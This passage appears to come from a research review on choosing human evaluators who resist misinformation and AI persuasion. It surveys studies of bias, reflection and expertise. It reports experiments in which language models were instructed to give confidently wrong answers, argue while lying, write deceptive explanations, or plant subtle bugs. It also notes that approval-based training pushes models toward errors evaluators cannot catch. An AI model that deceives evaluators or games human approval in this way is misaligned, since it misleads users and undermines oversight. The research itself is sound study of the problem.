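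Participants in the political study accepted 28% of the false headlines but rejected 54% of the true ones, so rejecting true headlines was the more common mistake. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* makes a similar argument about the field as a whole. It argues that people are fairly good at telling true from false, and that their strong partisan bias consists more of rejecting unwelcome truths than of believing welcome falsehoods.

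### Bias and confidence

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weakness that leads a person to accept a falsehood, such as a low threshold for judging claims true, from the cause of that weakness. A remedy that works for one weakness may not work for another.

Four earlier experiments with 2,423 participants support this. Gawronski and colleagues found that partisan bias, their term for myside bias about politics, predicted belief in false headlines better than discernment did, though they did not include the general threshold in that comparison. Bias and discernment were almost unrelated, with correlations between −.02 and .17, so people who were good at telling true from false were about as biased as everyone else. In one experiment that varied how much participants reflected on the headlines, more reflection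 improved discernment but did not reduce the bias.

Participants who thought they were good at spotting made-up news were more biased in their judgments, although this finding was exploratory. This is a reason to be wary of candidates' opinions of their own judgment.

Researchers using other materials have also found that bias matters a great deal. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (Nahon, Ng and Gawronski, 2024) reported a strong bias towards claims that matched people's attitudes in three experiments with 961 Americans and Britons. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) concluded that myside bias and partisanship explained susceptibility better than analytical thinking did.

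*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that compares how well someone judges factual claims when the correct verdict suits the left and when it suits the right. For example, one claim might be that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year. They are not, and Stolp and colleagues class this as a fact that suits the right. In two German samples of 446 and 1,359 people, bias was distinct from both education and political knowledge. People who were biased about climate and energy also tended to be biased about crime and migration, but the link was only moderate. So myside bias is at least partly a lasting trait, although it isn't detected by the usual questionnaires. Employers who want to screen for it would have to test it directly, with claims from both sides.

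### Modest effects for health misinformation

*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) tested 634 people at five Chilean universities, nearly all of them students. Each person judged 32 headlines about COVID-19. CRT scores correlated only weakly with discernment (.18) and the false acceptance rate (−.17). Belief in pseudoscience predicted the false acceptance rate much better, with a correlation of .40.

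The CRT's effect may be small partly because the headlines were too easy to judge. Participants accepted 91% of the true headlines and only 9% of the false ones, which left little room for scores to differ. Discernment on the odd-numbered headlines correlated only .40 with discernment on the even-numbered ones. Correcting for that unreliability would raise the CRT's correlation with discernment from .18 to about .24, which is closer to what Hubeny and colleagues found but still modest.

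Puebla and colleagues also measured what they call naïve skepticism, a habit of dismissing information from science or government without weighing the evidence. People who scored higher on this trait accepted more of the false headlines, with correlations of about .28, and had worse discernment. A company looking for skeptical evaluators would need to avoid selecting people who merely distrust science or government.

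### Do reflective people just defend their side better?

So far, cognitive reflection seems to help a little or do no harm. One group of researchers has argued that it can do harm when people care about the answer. They argue that people reason about politics like lawyers, defending the side they already favor, and that better reasoners are better at this. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* calls this the motivated cognition account and contrasts it with the classical reasoning account, in which thinking generally helps people find the truth.

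The best-known evidence for the first account is an experiment on numeracy, or skill with numbers, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017). Participants saw a study's results in a table of four numbers and had to say what they showed. For some participants the study was about a skin cream, and for others gun control. The table was designed to mislead anyone who only glanced at it. In an invented example, crime fell in 200 cities with a gun ban and rose in 100, while in cities without one it fell in 90 and rose in 30. The 200 stands out and makes the ban look effective, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, compared with 75% of the others.

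Numerate people did better than less numerate people on the skin cream version. On the gun control version, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most about what the same data showed. If that were generally true, hiring evaluators who reason well could make political bias in their judgments worse.

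But other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had replied that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. So Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel would be good enough. They used the original numbers and added four other political topics, including immigration and taxes.

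More numerate people were more accurate, and by almost the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their political side (the regression slopes were 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, political identity had a clear effect on people with below-average numeracy and almost none on the rest, though the difference between the groups could be chance. Overall, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side, and neither numeracy nor prior beliefs about the topic accounted for this.

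The evidence from headlines also mostly favors the classical account. According to *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher CRT scores had better discernment, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalyzed those data in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* and found a large partisan bias that was not linked to CRT scores. In a much larger experiment with 34,286 people in 16 countries, Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that more analytic people had better discernment in every country. One exception is a study by Calvillo and Smelter, cited in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, which found the opposite of Pennycook and Rand's result.

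Sultan and colleagues did find a small effect of the kind Kahan predicted. Political fit shifted the threshold by about 0.37 for people with high CRT scores and about 0.21 for people with low ones. They advise caution because the effect is so small and large representative studies have failed to find it. Going by the rates their estimates imply, even if the effect is real, it is too small to cancel the benefit of reflection.

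| Share of headlines accepted | High CRT score | Low CRT score |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits own side | 24% | 40% |
| False, suits other side | 14% | 32% |
| True, suits own side | 79% | 73% |
| True, suits other side | 67% | 65% |

Reflective people would accept far fewer false claims, whether or not they wanted them to be true. Their advantage nearly disappears only for true claims they would rather not believe. Both accounts are therefore partly right, but the classical account is closer to right about who gets fooled.

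This bias could come from a wish to protect one's side, or from Democrats and Republicans knowing different facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers ran two experiments with 1,411 American adults and assigned each participant an identity at random, so that the groups did not differ in prior knowledge. Participants still had a lower threshold for accepting claims that suited their new identity. Loyalty alone can apparently produce some bias, even when people received the identity only minutes earlier.

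### From a headline to a long answer

A headline is a single sentence, and participants usually judge it without looking anything up, so they rely on what they already know, how plausible it sounds and sometimes who published it. An evaluator with a long technical answer has reasoning to check, but the mistake may be one bad step among twenty good ones, and noticing that something sounds absurd won't help much in finding it.

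Pennycook and Rand found that the link between scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and the ability to tell true headlines from false ones depended on how plausible the headlines were, which suggests that reflective people were partly using extreme implausibility as a clue. Wrong answers from a model trained on human approval have fewer obvious flaws, so reflective people could have less of an advantage in judging them. But a technical question with a tempting wrong answer is much more like a CRT problem than a headline is, so the CRT might predict who is fooled better than it does for headlines. Experiments with chatbots have tested this directly.

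Evaluators also can't rely on the source as much as news readers can, because the answers a company asks them to rate often come from the same model. Party loyalty is irrelevant to most bugs and proofs, though an evaluator may still favor an answer that agrees with their own first guess.

The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues is the closest of these to an evaluator's work, because participants had to interpret data and could calculate the right answer. Its results are encouraging for anyone who wants to hire by ability. But the table came without an argument, whereas a model's wrong answer would come with a fluent explanation of why the 200 cities settle the matter. An evaluator who wasn't sure how to do the calculation might well accept that explanation.

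Familiarity could be a bigger problem for evaluators than for newspaper readers. If one person rates many answers to the same question, and the model keeps making the same mistake, the false claim will be familiar by the fifth or sixth answer. Reflective evaluators may be no safer from this than anyone else.

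## Do reflective people resist wrong answers from AI?

Three teams have tested this with answers from language models, and their results seem to conflict. Shaw and Nave found that people who were more intelligent or who enjoyed thinking were less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoyed thinking were slightly harder to persuade. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found no clear evidence that a high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) protected people. The teams gave people different things to judge, and their estimates are imprecise, which could explain much of the conflict.

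### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people and seven CRT problems, which they reworded so that fewer people would recognize them. Most participants could ask ChatGPT for help as often as they liked. They didn't know that hidden instructions controlled its answers. It gave the correct answer on about half of the problems, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

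In Study 1, the 121 of 359 participants who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. The other 238 opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These rates give a discernment (d′) of only about 0.6 and a very low threshold for following advice (c of about −1.1).

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was also the one that comes to mind first. Accuracy fell from 45.8% without a chatbot to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong. If the advice affected only those who opened the chat, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of the cases where someone read it. Most of the others who followed it would probably have been wrong without it. This distinction doesn't matter for training a model, since an evaluator who accepts a wrong answer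 for either reason still rewards it.

Relying on the chatbot was reasonable on average. When it was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%, so people with a chatbot solved about 51% of the problems overall, 5 percentage points more than people without one. But they also became overconfident. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it wasn't noticeably lower among those who happened to get more wrong advice.

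### Who followed the wrong advice?

The table shows how trust in AI, fluid intelligence and need for cognition changed the odds of four outcomes. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, and a ratio of 0.5 means they halve.

| One standard deviation higher in | Opening the chat (Study 1) | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong (Study 1) | Following wrong advice after opening the chat (Study 1) | Following wrong advice instead of correcting it (all studies) |
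|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 | 4.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (no clear effect) | 1.96 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (no clear effect) | 0.46 |

These effects are large. Based on the last column, someone who would otherwise follow wrong advice 80% of the time would follow it about 95% of the time if they were one standard deviation higher in trust. The rate would instead be about 65% if they were one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and about 60% if they were one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence.

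In Study 1, need for cognition seemed to work differently from intelligence. People who scored high on it opened the chat less often and were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. But once they had read wrong advice, they showed no clear sign of rejecting it more often than other people did. Evaluators have to read the model's answer, so a trait that only makes people avoid the chatbot would not help in hiring evaluators.

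In the combined data, need for cognition did predict correcting wrong advice after reading it. This is compatible with the Study 1 estimate, whose 95% confidence interval (0.36 to 1.51) includes the combined estimate of 0.46. Study 1 was too small to settle the question.

In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice. But that analysis combined correct and wrong advice, so it would not have detected a trait that led people to accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the wrong advice. In the same study, people who used the chatbot at least twice were as intelligent as those who rarely used it, but they trusted AI more and had a lower need for cognition.

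### Deadlines, rewards and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. The deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on problems without the chatbot. It had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice, which they did 74.6% of the time without the deadline and 72.3% with it.

The deadline mainly made people worse at finding the right answer themselves. In the combined data, people under time pressure rejected about 20% of the wrong advice but gave the correct answer in only about 6% of cases. Evaluators who mark answers as right or wrong don't have to supply better ones, so a deadline might harm them less than it harmed these participants.

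In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). The rewarded group was therefore better at telling good advice from bad (discernment of about 1.2, compared with 0.3), but its general suspicion of the chatbot was similar (threshold of −0.8, compared with −1.0).

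That is a big improvement, though these people still followed most of the wrong advice. Because they got the money and the feedback together, we can't tell which helped. Many evaluators get no such feedback, since a company that already knew the right answers would have less need for evaluators.

### Advisers that argue their case

Jones and colleagues gave people an AI adviser that could reply to objections. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. For example, they had to say whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards or backwards (it moves forwards). They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with the adviser, a language model that was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser was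 always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
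| 1 (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 of 420 students) | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults online) | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the last conversation of Experiment 3, the participant had started out right and the adviser was always wrong. In the other experiments, the adviser was right about half the time. The remaining students in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation, and other participants in Experiment 4 talked to a person.

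When people weren't told the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People who were told the answers started to discount a bad adviser, but they didn't always act on what they had learned. In Experiment 1, people with the adviser that was never right rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice on the last question, which they knew little about.

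Arguments also affected whether participants switched answers. In Experiment 3, participants switched 42% of the time after a conversation but only 17% after a hint that named an answer without giving reasons. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers.

Participants were harder to persuade when they were surer of their own answers. Confidence made a bigger difference when those answers were right. According to a model of the trials in which the adviser's past record gave no clue, people who were right gave up their answer 82% of the time when they were 50% confident and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. For people who were wrong, the rate fell only from 83% to 77% between the same confidence levels.

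But a company would gain little by hiring confident people, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On those same trials, language models persuaded people 81% of the time when the models were right and 71% of the time when they were wrong, a discernment of only about 0.3.

### A small benefit from enjoying thought

In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. One of its ten parts measured need for cognition. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that part were about 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to the adviser's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards it.

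When researchers test ten parts of a questionnaire, one may look important by luck. After a correction for this, the result for confidence stayed below the usual cutoff (p = .009), but the result for switching just missed it (p = .054). The total score on the questionnaire gave similar estimates in all three experiments, though only Experiment 3 gave a clear result for switching by itself. So the benefit is probably real but small. People hired only from the top half for need for cognition would switch about 3 percentage points less often than people hired at random, perhaps 67% of the time instead of 70%.

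The analysis can show that people who enjoy thinking are harder to persuade, but not that they are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. This is because it combined advisers who were right with advisers who were wrong, and adjusted for the difference in their average success. People who enjoy thinking may resist both kinds of adviser equally, in which case they would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

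Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident before they talked to the adviser, but they were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade. But only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so these results are weak evidence about experts.

### Explanations for false headlines

Danry and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). About half the participants judged news headlines, and the rest judged trivia. After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-3, an early language model, had written to support it.

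The averages below, worked out from their regression for headlines, show how much the wrong verdicts mattered.

| What the AI provided | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

When the AI gave a wrong verdict with an explanation, people found false headlines more believable than true ones. For trivia, a wrong verdict was about as persuasive without an explanation as with one.

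Danry and colleagues then tested whether wrong verdicts had less effect on people who scored higher on a three-question CRT. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on average. The estimated increase was 0.09 points smaller for someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the CRT, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .20). Explanations appeared to cancel this small advantage, though that could also be chance.

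This is weaker evidence against the CRT than it sounds. A p-value of .20 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to +0.05, so reflective people might have been up to a third less affected by the bare verdicts. The test also measured only how much a wrong verdict changed people's beliefs. Reflective people may still have been better at judging the headlines before they saw the AI's verdict, as they were in the studies without AI.

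In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) later presented the results for the 589 people who judged headlines, and again concluded that cognitive reflection does not necessarily protect people.

Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more when they received a deceptive explanation. This result needs correcting because the number they give, 0.18, measures how much the deceptive explanation changed the link between self-rated knowledge and belief, not the link itself. To get the link, we have to add the other terms in their regression.

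With a deceptive explanation, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines only about 0.05 points less, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 points less in the other three conditions. Deceptive explanations therefore removed most of the advantage of feeling knowledgeable, but didn't turn it into a clear disadvantage.

### Why did the teams get different results?

One reason is that Shaw and Nave's task was much like a reasoning test. CRT problems, like many questions on fluid intelligence tests, contain all the information needed to solve them. People who do well on one tend to do well on the other, and someone who can solve the problem will notice that the chatbot's answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave's results may mostly show that people who can do a task are harder to fool about it. That is useful to an employer, but testing candidates on the task would be more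 direct.

Wrong answers to CRT problems may also be unusually easy to expose. One of the questions that Jones and colleagues used is a reworded CRT problem. It asks when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The tempting answer is day 5, but the correct answer is day 9. GPT-4.5 abandoned the wrong answer in 54% of the conversations where it was supposed to defend it, while the language models as a whole abandoned their position in only 8% of the conversations where they had to argue for something false. People who habitually check answers have a big advantage on questions like this one.

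Reflection is less useful when an explanation contains unfamiliar claims. One true headline in Danry and colleagues' experiment said that the news channel Newsmax was planning to expand. GPT-3 labeled it false and generated the explanation that Newsmax had just announced a restructuring to cut its costs and debt. The conclusion would be reasonable if that were true, so reflection alone would not reveal that the restructuring was made up. The reader would have to know the facts or look them up.

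Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they didn't logically support the verdict, raising belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points less. For example, one explanation argued that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize by describing an honor for his research on HIV. A careful reader could notice the mismatch without knowing who had won the prize.

The effects fit this account fairly well, since they were largest for self-contained puzzles, small for questions that mixed reasoning with facts, and absent or unclear for news. But none of the three teams compared these kinds of question in the same experiment. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition and fluid intelligence, Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition, and Danry and colleagues used the CRT. The differences in effect size could therefore come from the traits measured rather than the kinds of question.

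Danry and colleagues also suggest that reflective people may already have been about as good at judging headlines as they could be. This is hard to reconcile with their own results. After a wrong verdict, average belief was near the middle of the scale for both true and false headlines, so there was plenty of room for some people to do better than others.

Another possible explanation is that people who enjoyed thinking did well in Shaw and Nave's experiments because they avoided the chatbot, which the other teams' participants couldn't do. We can estimate how much this mattered in Study 1. Suppose people are right 20% of the time after reading wrong advice and 46% of the time without it. Someone with average need for cognition would open the chat on 53% of problems and get 32% right when the chatbot was wrong. Someone one standard deviation higher would open it on about 42%, which by itself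 would raise accuracy to only 35%.

The actual odds ratio of 1.86 implies accuracy of about 47%. Avoiding the chatbot therefore explains only a small part of the advantage, and the rest probably came from solving more problems unaided and rejecting more wrong advice. The estimate is rough because people probably opened the chat on the problems they found hardest, but it suggests that much of the advantage would remain if everyone had to read the chatbot's answer.

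The remaining disagreement may be partly noise. A three-question CRT can't rank people precisely, and Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition with only five questions. Such short tests make real effects look smaller. The intervals are also wide enough that all three sets of results, including the null result for headlines, are consistent with a modest benefit from reflection.

Evaluators are likely to see both kinds of wrong answer. A faulty proof is more like a CRT problem, because everything the evaluator needs may be on the page. The invented economic statistics that fooled one of Wen and colleagues' evaluators are more like the Newsmax explanation. An employer's reasoning test should therefore help more with the proof than with the statistics.

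### Does it help to distrust AI?

Trust in AI had the largest effect of the three traits that Shaw and Nave measured. It also mattered in Danry and colleagues' experiment, where a wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by about 0.8 points for someone with average trust and about 1.2 points for someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher. Trust made about as much difference when the AI explained its verdict. These results could be a reason for a company to hire people who distrust AI.

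The results for trivia suggest otherwise. The table shows how much more or less people believed a statement if they were one standard deviation higher in trust and saw only a verdict.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI called the statement true | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| AI called the statement false | −0.12 | −0.23 |

People who trusted AI moved further towards its verdict whether it was right or wrong. In Shaw and Nave's combined data, they also had a much larger gap in accuracy between problems with correct advice and problems with wrong advice. Trust therefore seems to make people more willing to accept what an AI system says without making them much better at judging whether it is right.

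A company that hired people who distrust AI would mostly get stricter evaluators, who would be no better at choosing between two answers from the same model.

It is also unclear whether trust leads people to follow the AI's advice or following the advice raises their trust. Both teams asked about trust after the main task, when participants had already followed or rejected the advice. Those who had followed it may have reported more trust to make sense of what they had just done. In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants had also just learned which of their answers were wrong, which could have lowered their trust in the chatbot that supplied them. Researchers would need to measure trust before people see any advice to know whether it predicts who will be fooled.

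## Does knowledge protect an evaluator?

Careful thinking alone couldn't expose GPT-3's invented story about Newsmax, so a company might look for evaluators with relevant knowledge. Knowing the subject of an answer seems to help a great deal when it lets an evaluator work out the answer or test it, and much less otherwise. Skill at checking claims also looks valuable. There is little sign that people who know how AI systems work, or which rhetorical tricks a persuasive answer might use, are harder to fool.

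### Experts looking for errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected long answers to difficult questions, some right and some wrong, and measured how well experts could tell them apart. For programming, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into working code, and the researchers kept only the buggy programs that GPT-4 failed to recognize as flawed. For medicine, they used GPT-4's answers to exam questions, choosing mostly questions it got wrong. For law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language with a formal grammar), GPT models argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, and experts judged the arguments one sentence at a time.

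| Material | Who judged it | Correct items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Discernment (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | Programmers | 99% | 2% | 4.4 |
| Arguments about Lojban | One expert | 99% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Arguments about law | One expert | 96% | 18% | 2.7 |
| Arguments about surgery | Majority vote of three clinicians | 92% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |

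The programmers almost never accepted a buggy program, unlike the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The clinician, however, accepted more than half of the wrong medical answers.

The table isn't a fair ranking of the professions, because the material differed so much in difficulty. In law, surgery and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which their reviewers disagreed, which removed the hardest cases. The medical questions were hard by design, although the researchers dropped 97 that both reviewing doctors had answered differently from the official key.

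The clinician's poor score probably wasn't a fluke, because the doctors who reviewed the medical answers also missed many errors. Two doctors reviewed each of the 319 answers. They could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on a question. GPT-4 was right on only 20% of these questions, yet the second reviewers agreed with it about 54% of the time. Even if they accepted every correct answer, they must have accepted more than 40% of the wrong ones. This estimate assumes that the official answers are right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that a few are wrong or reflect American practice, while most of the doctors had trained in Britain.

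More senior doctors weren't noticeably better. Nine doctors shared the job of second reviewer, and their own answers matched the official ones between 51% and 59% of the time. One who hadn't yet finished registering to practice tied for the second-highest match rate. Most of the nine reviewed about 35 questions, so luck alone would typically produce a spread of about 20 points among nine equally good doctors.

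*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar result from another field. Researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed with each assessment. The experts gave low scores to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which implies a discernment of about 1.1. They may not have believed all of the other 56%, since a middle score counted as a miss. They also rarely changed their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's, whether it was right (17%) or wrong (21%). So they were much more likely to miss an error than to adopt it in their own ratings.

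An expert can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues used a language model to check whether each expert had identified the same error as the original reviewers. The Lojban expert rejected 87% of the flawed sentences and identified the same error in 87% of all flawed sentences. The legal expert rejected 82% but identified the same error in only 59% of all flawed sentences, so the stated reason didn't match in more than a quarter of this expert's rejections. Some of those reasons may also have been valid. But if an evaluator rejects a sound step and overlooks the real mistake, the model could learn to avoid the sound step instead of the mistake.

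### Experts and novices

The figures for experts don't show how a novice would have done on the same answers, and comparing different studies can be misleading. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot. 27% called a wrong answer about chest pain accurate, and 22% said the same of a wrong answer about a rash. The clinician, who accepted 56%, was judging exam questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong, so the lower rates don't show that these 115 people were harder to fool.

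*Human vs. artificial intelligence* comes closer to a direct comparison. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, apparently one person at each level, judged the same answers to 70 questions about medicines. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from a physician.

| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers flagged as factually wrong | 46% | 33% | 56% |
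| Physician answers flagged as factually wrong | 6% | 7% | 17% |
| Preferred the physician's answer | 99% | 97% | 100% |

There is no gold label, so nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate. If the expert was right about all 39 chatbot answers they flagged, the advanced evaluator missed at least 16 and the beginner at least seven. On that assumption, more training didn't reliably lead to fewer misses. But the expert also flagged three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did, so the expert may simply have been stricter.

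When the three compared answers in pairs, they nearly always agreed, so a company that relies on comparisons would have gained almost nothing by paying for the expert. They may have agreed because the answers in each pair differed so much in quality. A model trained to be convincing would make the choice harder.

Self-rated expertise is even less useful than job title, and it predicted little about who was fooled in the experiments by Marin and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) grouped 85 people by their self-rated knowledge of energy use in buildings and of AI. The participants then used GPT-4o to find ways to cut a household's energy bill. Only one of 20 measures of how they worked and what they concluded differed between the groups (p = .037), which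 is about what chance would produce across 20 tests.

Jung and colleagues didn't give people deliberately wrong answers, so their experiment is weak evidence about being fooled. They also review earlier studies that found more benefit from expertise. In one, by Nourani and colleagues, experts adjusted their trust in an AI system as they saw how well it performed, while novices kept relying on it too much no matter how often it was wrong.

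### When should expertise help?

The programmers probably did so well because they could test the answers. They had to supply an input on which a program failed to call it wrong, or four inputs that it handled properly to call it correct. A clinician reading an exam answer can't try out the treatment and has to rely on memory, published guidance and a sense of what is plausible.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let k be the share of questions that an evaluator can settle without relying on the model's argument, by working out the answer or testing it. Suppose the evaluator rejects every wrong answer to those questions. On the rest, the evaluator goes by plausibility and accepts a share f of the wrong answers. Then

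false acceptance rate = (1 − k) × f

Suppose an expert can settle 80% of the questions, a novice can settle 20%, and both accept 60% of the wrong answers they can't settle. The expert's false acceptance rate is 12% and the novice's is 48%. If the questions get harder, so that the expert can settle only 10% and the novice none, the rates become 54% and 60%. The expert's advantage shrinks from 36 percentage points to 6, although the expert knows as much as before.

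Expertise should therefore matter most on questions that the expert can settle and the novice can't. In medicine, many doctors may already be unable to settle the hardest questions. Nearly all the AI models that Recchia and colleagues tested, the newest from February 2025, were better than the clinician at telling correct medical answers from wrong ones.

Training on human approval makes this worse by pushing a language model towards the wrong answers that the expert can't expose.

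Another assumption of the model is that experts do every check they can. Wen and colleagues' students could run the programs but relied on a few simple tests. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. One noticed that an answer combined two states that can't occur together, which takes knowledge of the subject. But only one set out to check whether the system's citations were correct, which takes little more than a search. The others found wrong citations only by accident.

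### Knowing how to check a claim

People can often catch errors about subjects they know. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) cites a study in which people who knew more about cars found more of the errors in Wikipedia. But nobody is an expert on everything a chatbot writes about, so it would be useful to find people who can check claims outside their own field.

Wineburg and McGrew compared how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluated websites. They expected the historians to do well, because judging where a document comes from is a large part of a historian's work. In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from the websites of two organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics was the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians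 was a group of a few hundred that had split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants evaluated an article against raising the minimum wage. The article's website called its sponsor a nonpartisan research organization, but a public relations firm working for restaurants and hotels had created both the website and the sponsor.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
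|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of conclusions about the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Quality of conclusions about the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40% |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

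All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers recognized the reliable source as well as the misleading one, so they weren't just suspicious of everything.

Unlike the others, the fact-checkers spent very little time reading the original page. One looked at the College's site for eight seconds, searched for the organization's name, read the Wikipedia entry and some of its sources, and only then returned to the article. By then he understood that a phrase about not singling out any group of pupils was an objection to programs for gay students. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the fact-checkers opened new browser tabs instead of scrolling down the page.

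The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and judged it by its appearance. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's list of references, and several said it made them trust the article more. Students mentioned the logo, the abstract, the clear headings and the lack of advertisements. Some historians tried to look elsewhere but searched badly. One typed the minimum wage website's address with a space in the middle, got a page of results from the organization she was trying to investigate, and gave up. Two historians worked much as the fact-checkers did.

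The tasks closely resemble fact-checkers' usual work, so their advantage over evaluators with other strengths would probably be smaller on a different kind of problem. The groups had only ten people each, but the gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

An AI answer can have the same features that misled the historians, such as references, technical language and a tidy layout. If the model made up a statistic, an evaluator who searches for its source has a good chance of finding out. Searching is less useful for finding a bad step in a new proof or a bug in a new program, because nobody has written about the proof or program yet. It also works only if the company gives evaluators a browser and enough time. Fact-checkers needed only a few minutes in Wineburg and McGrew's tasks, but they were checking one organization at a time, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims.

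### Knowing about AI

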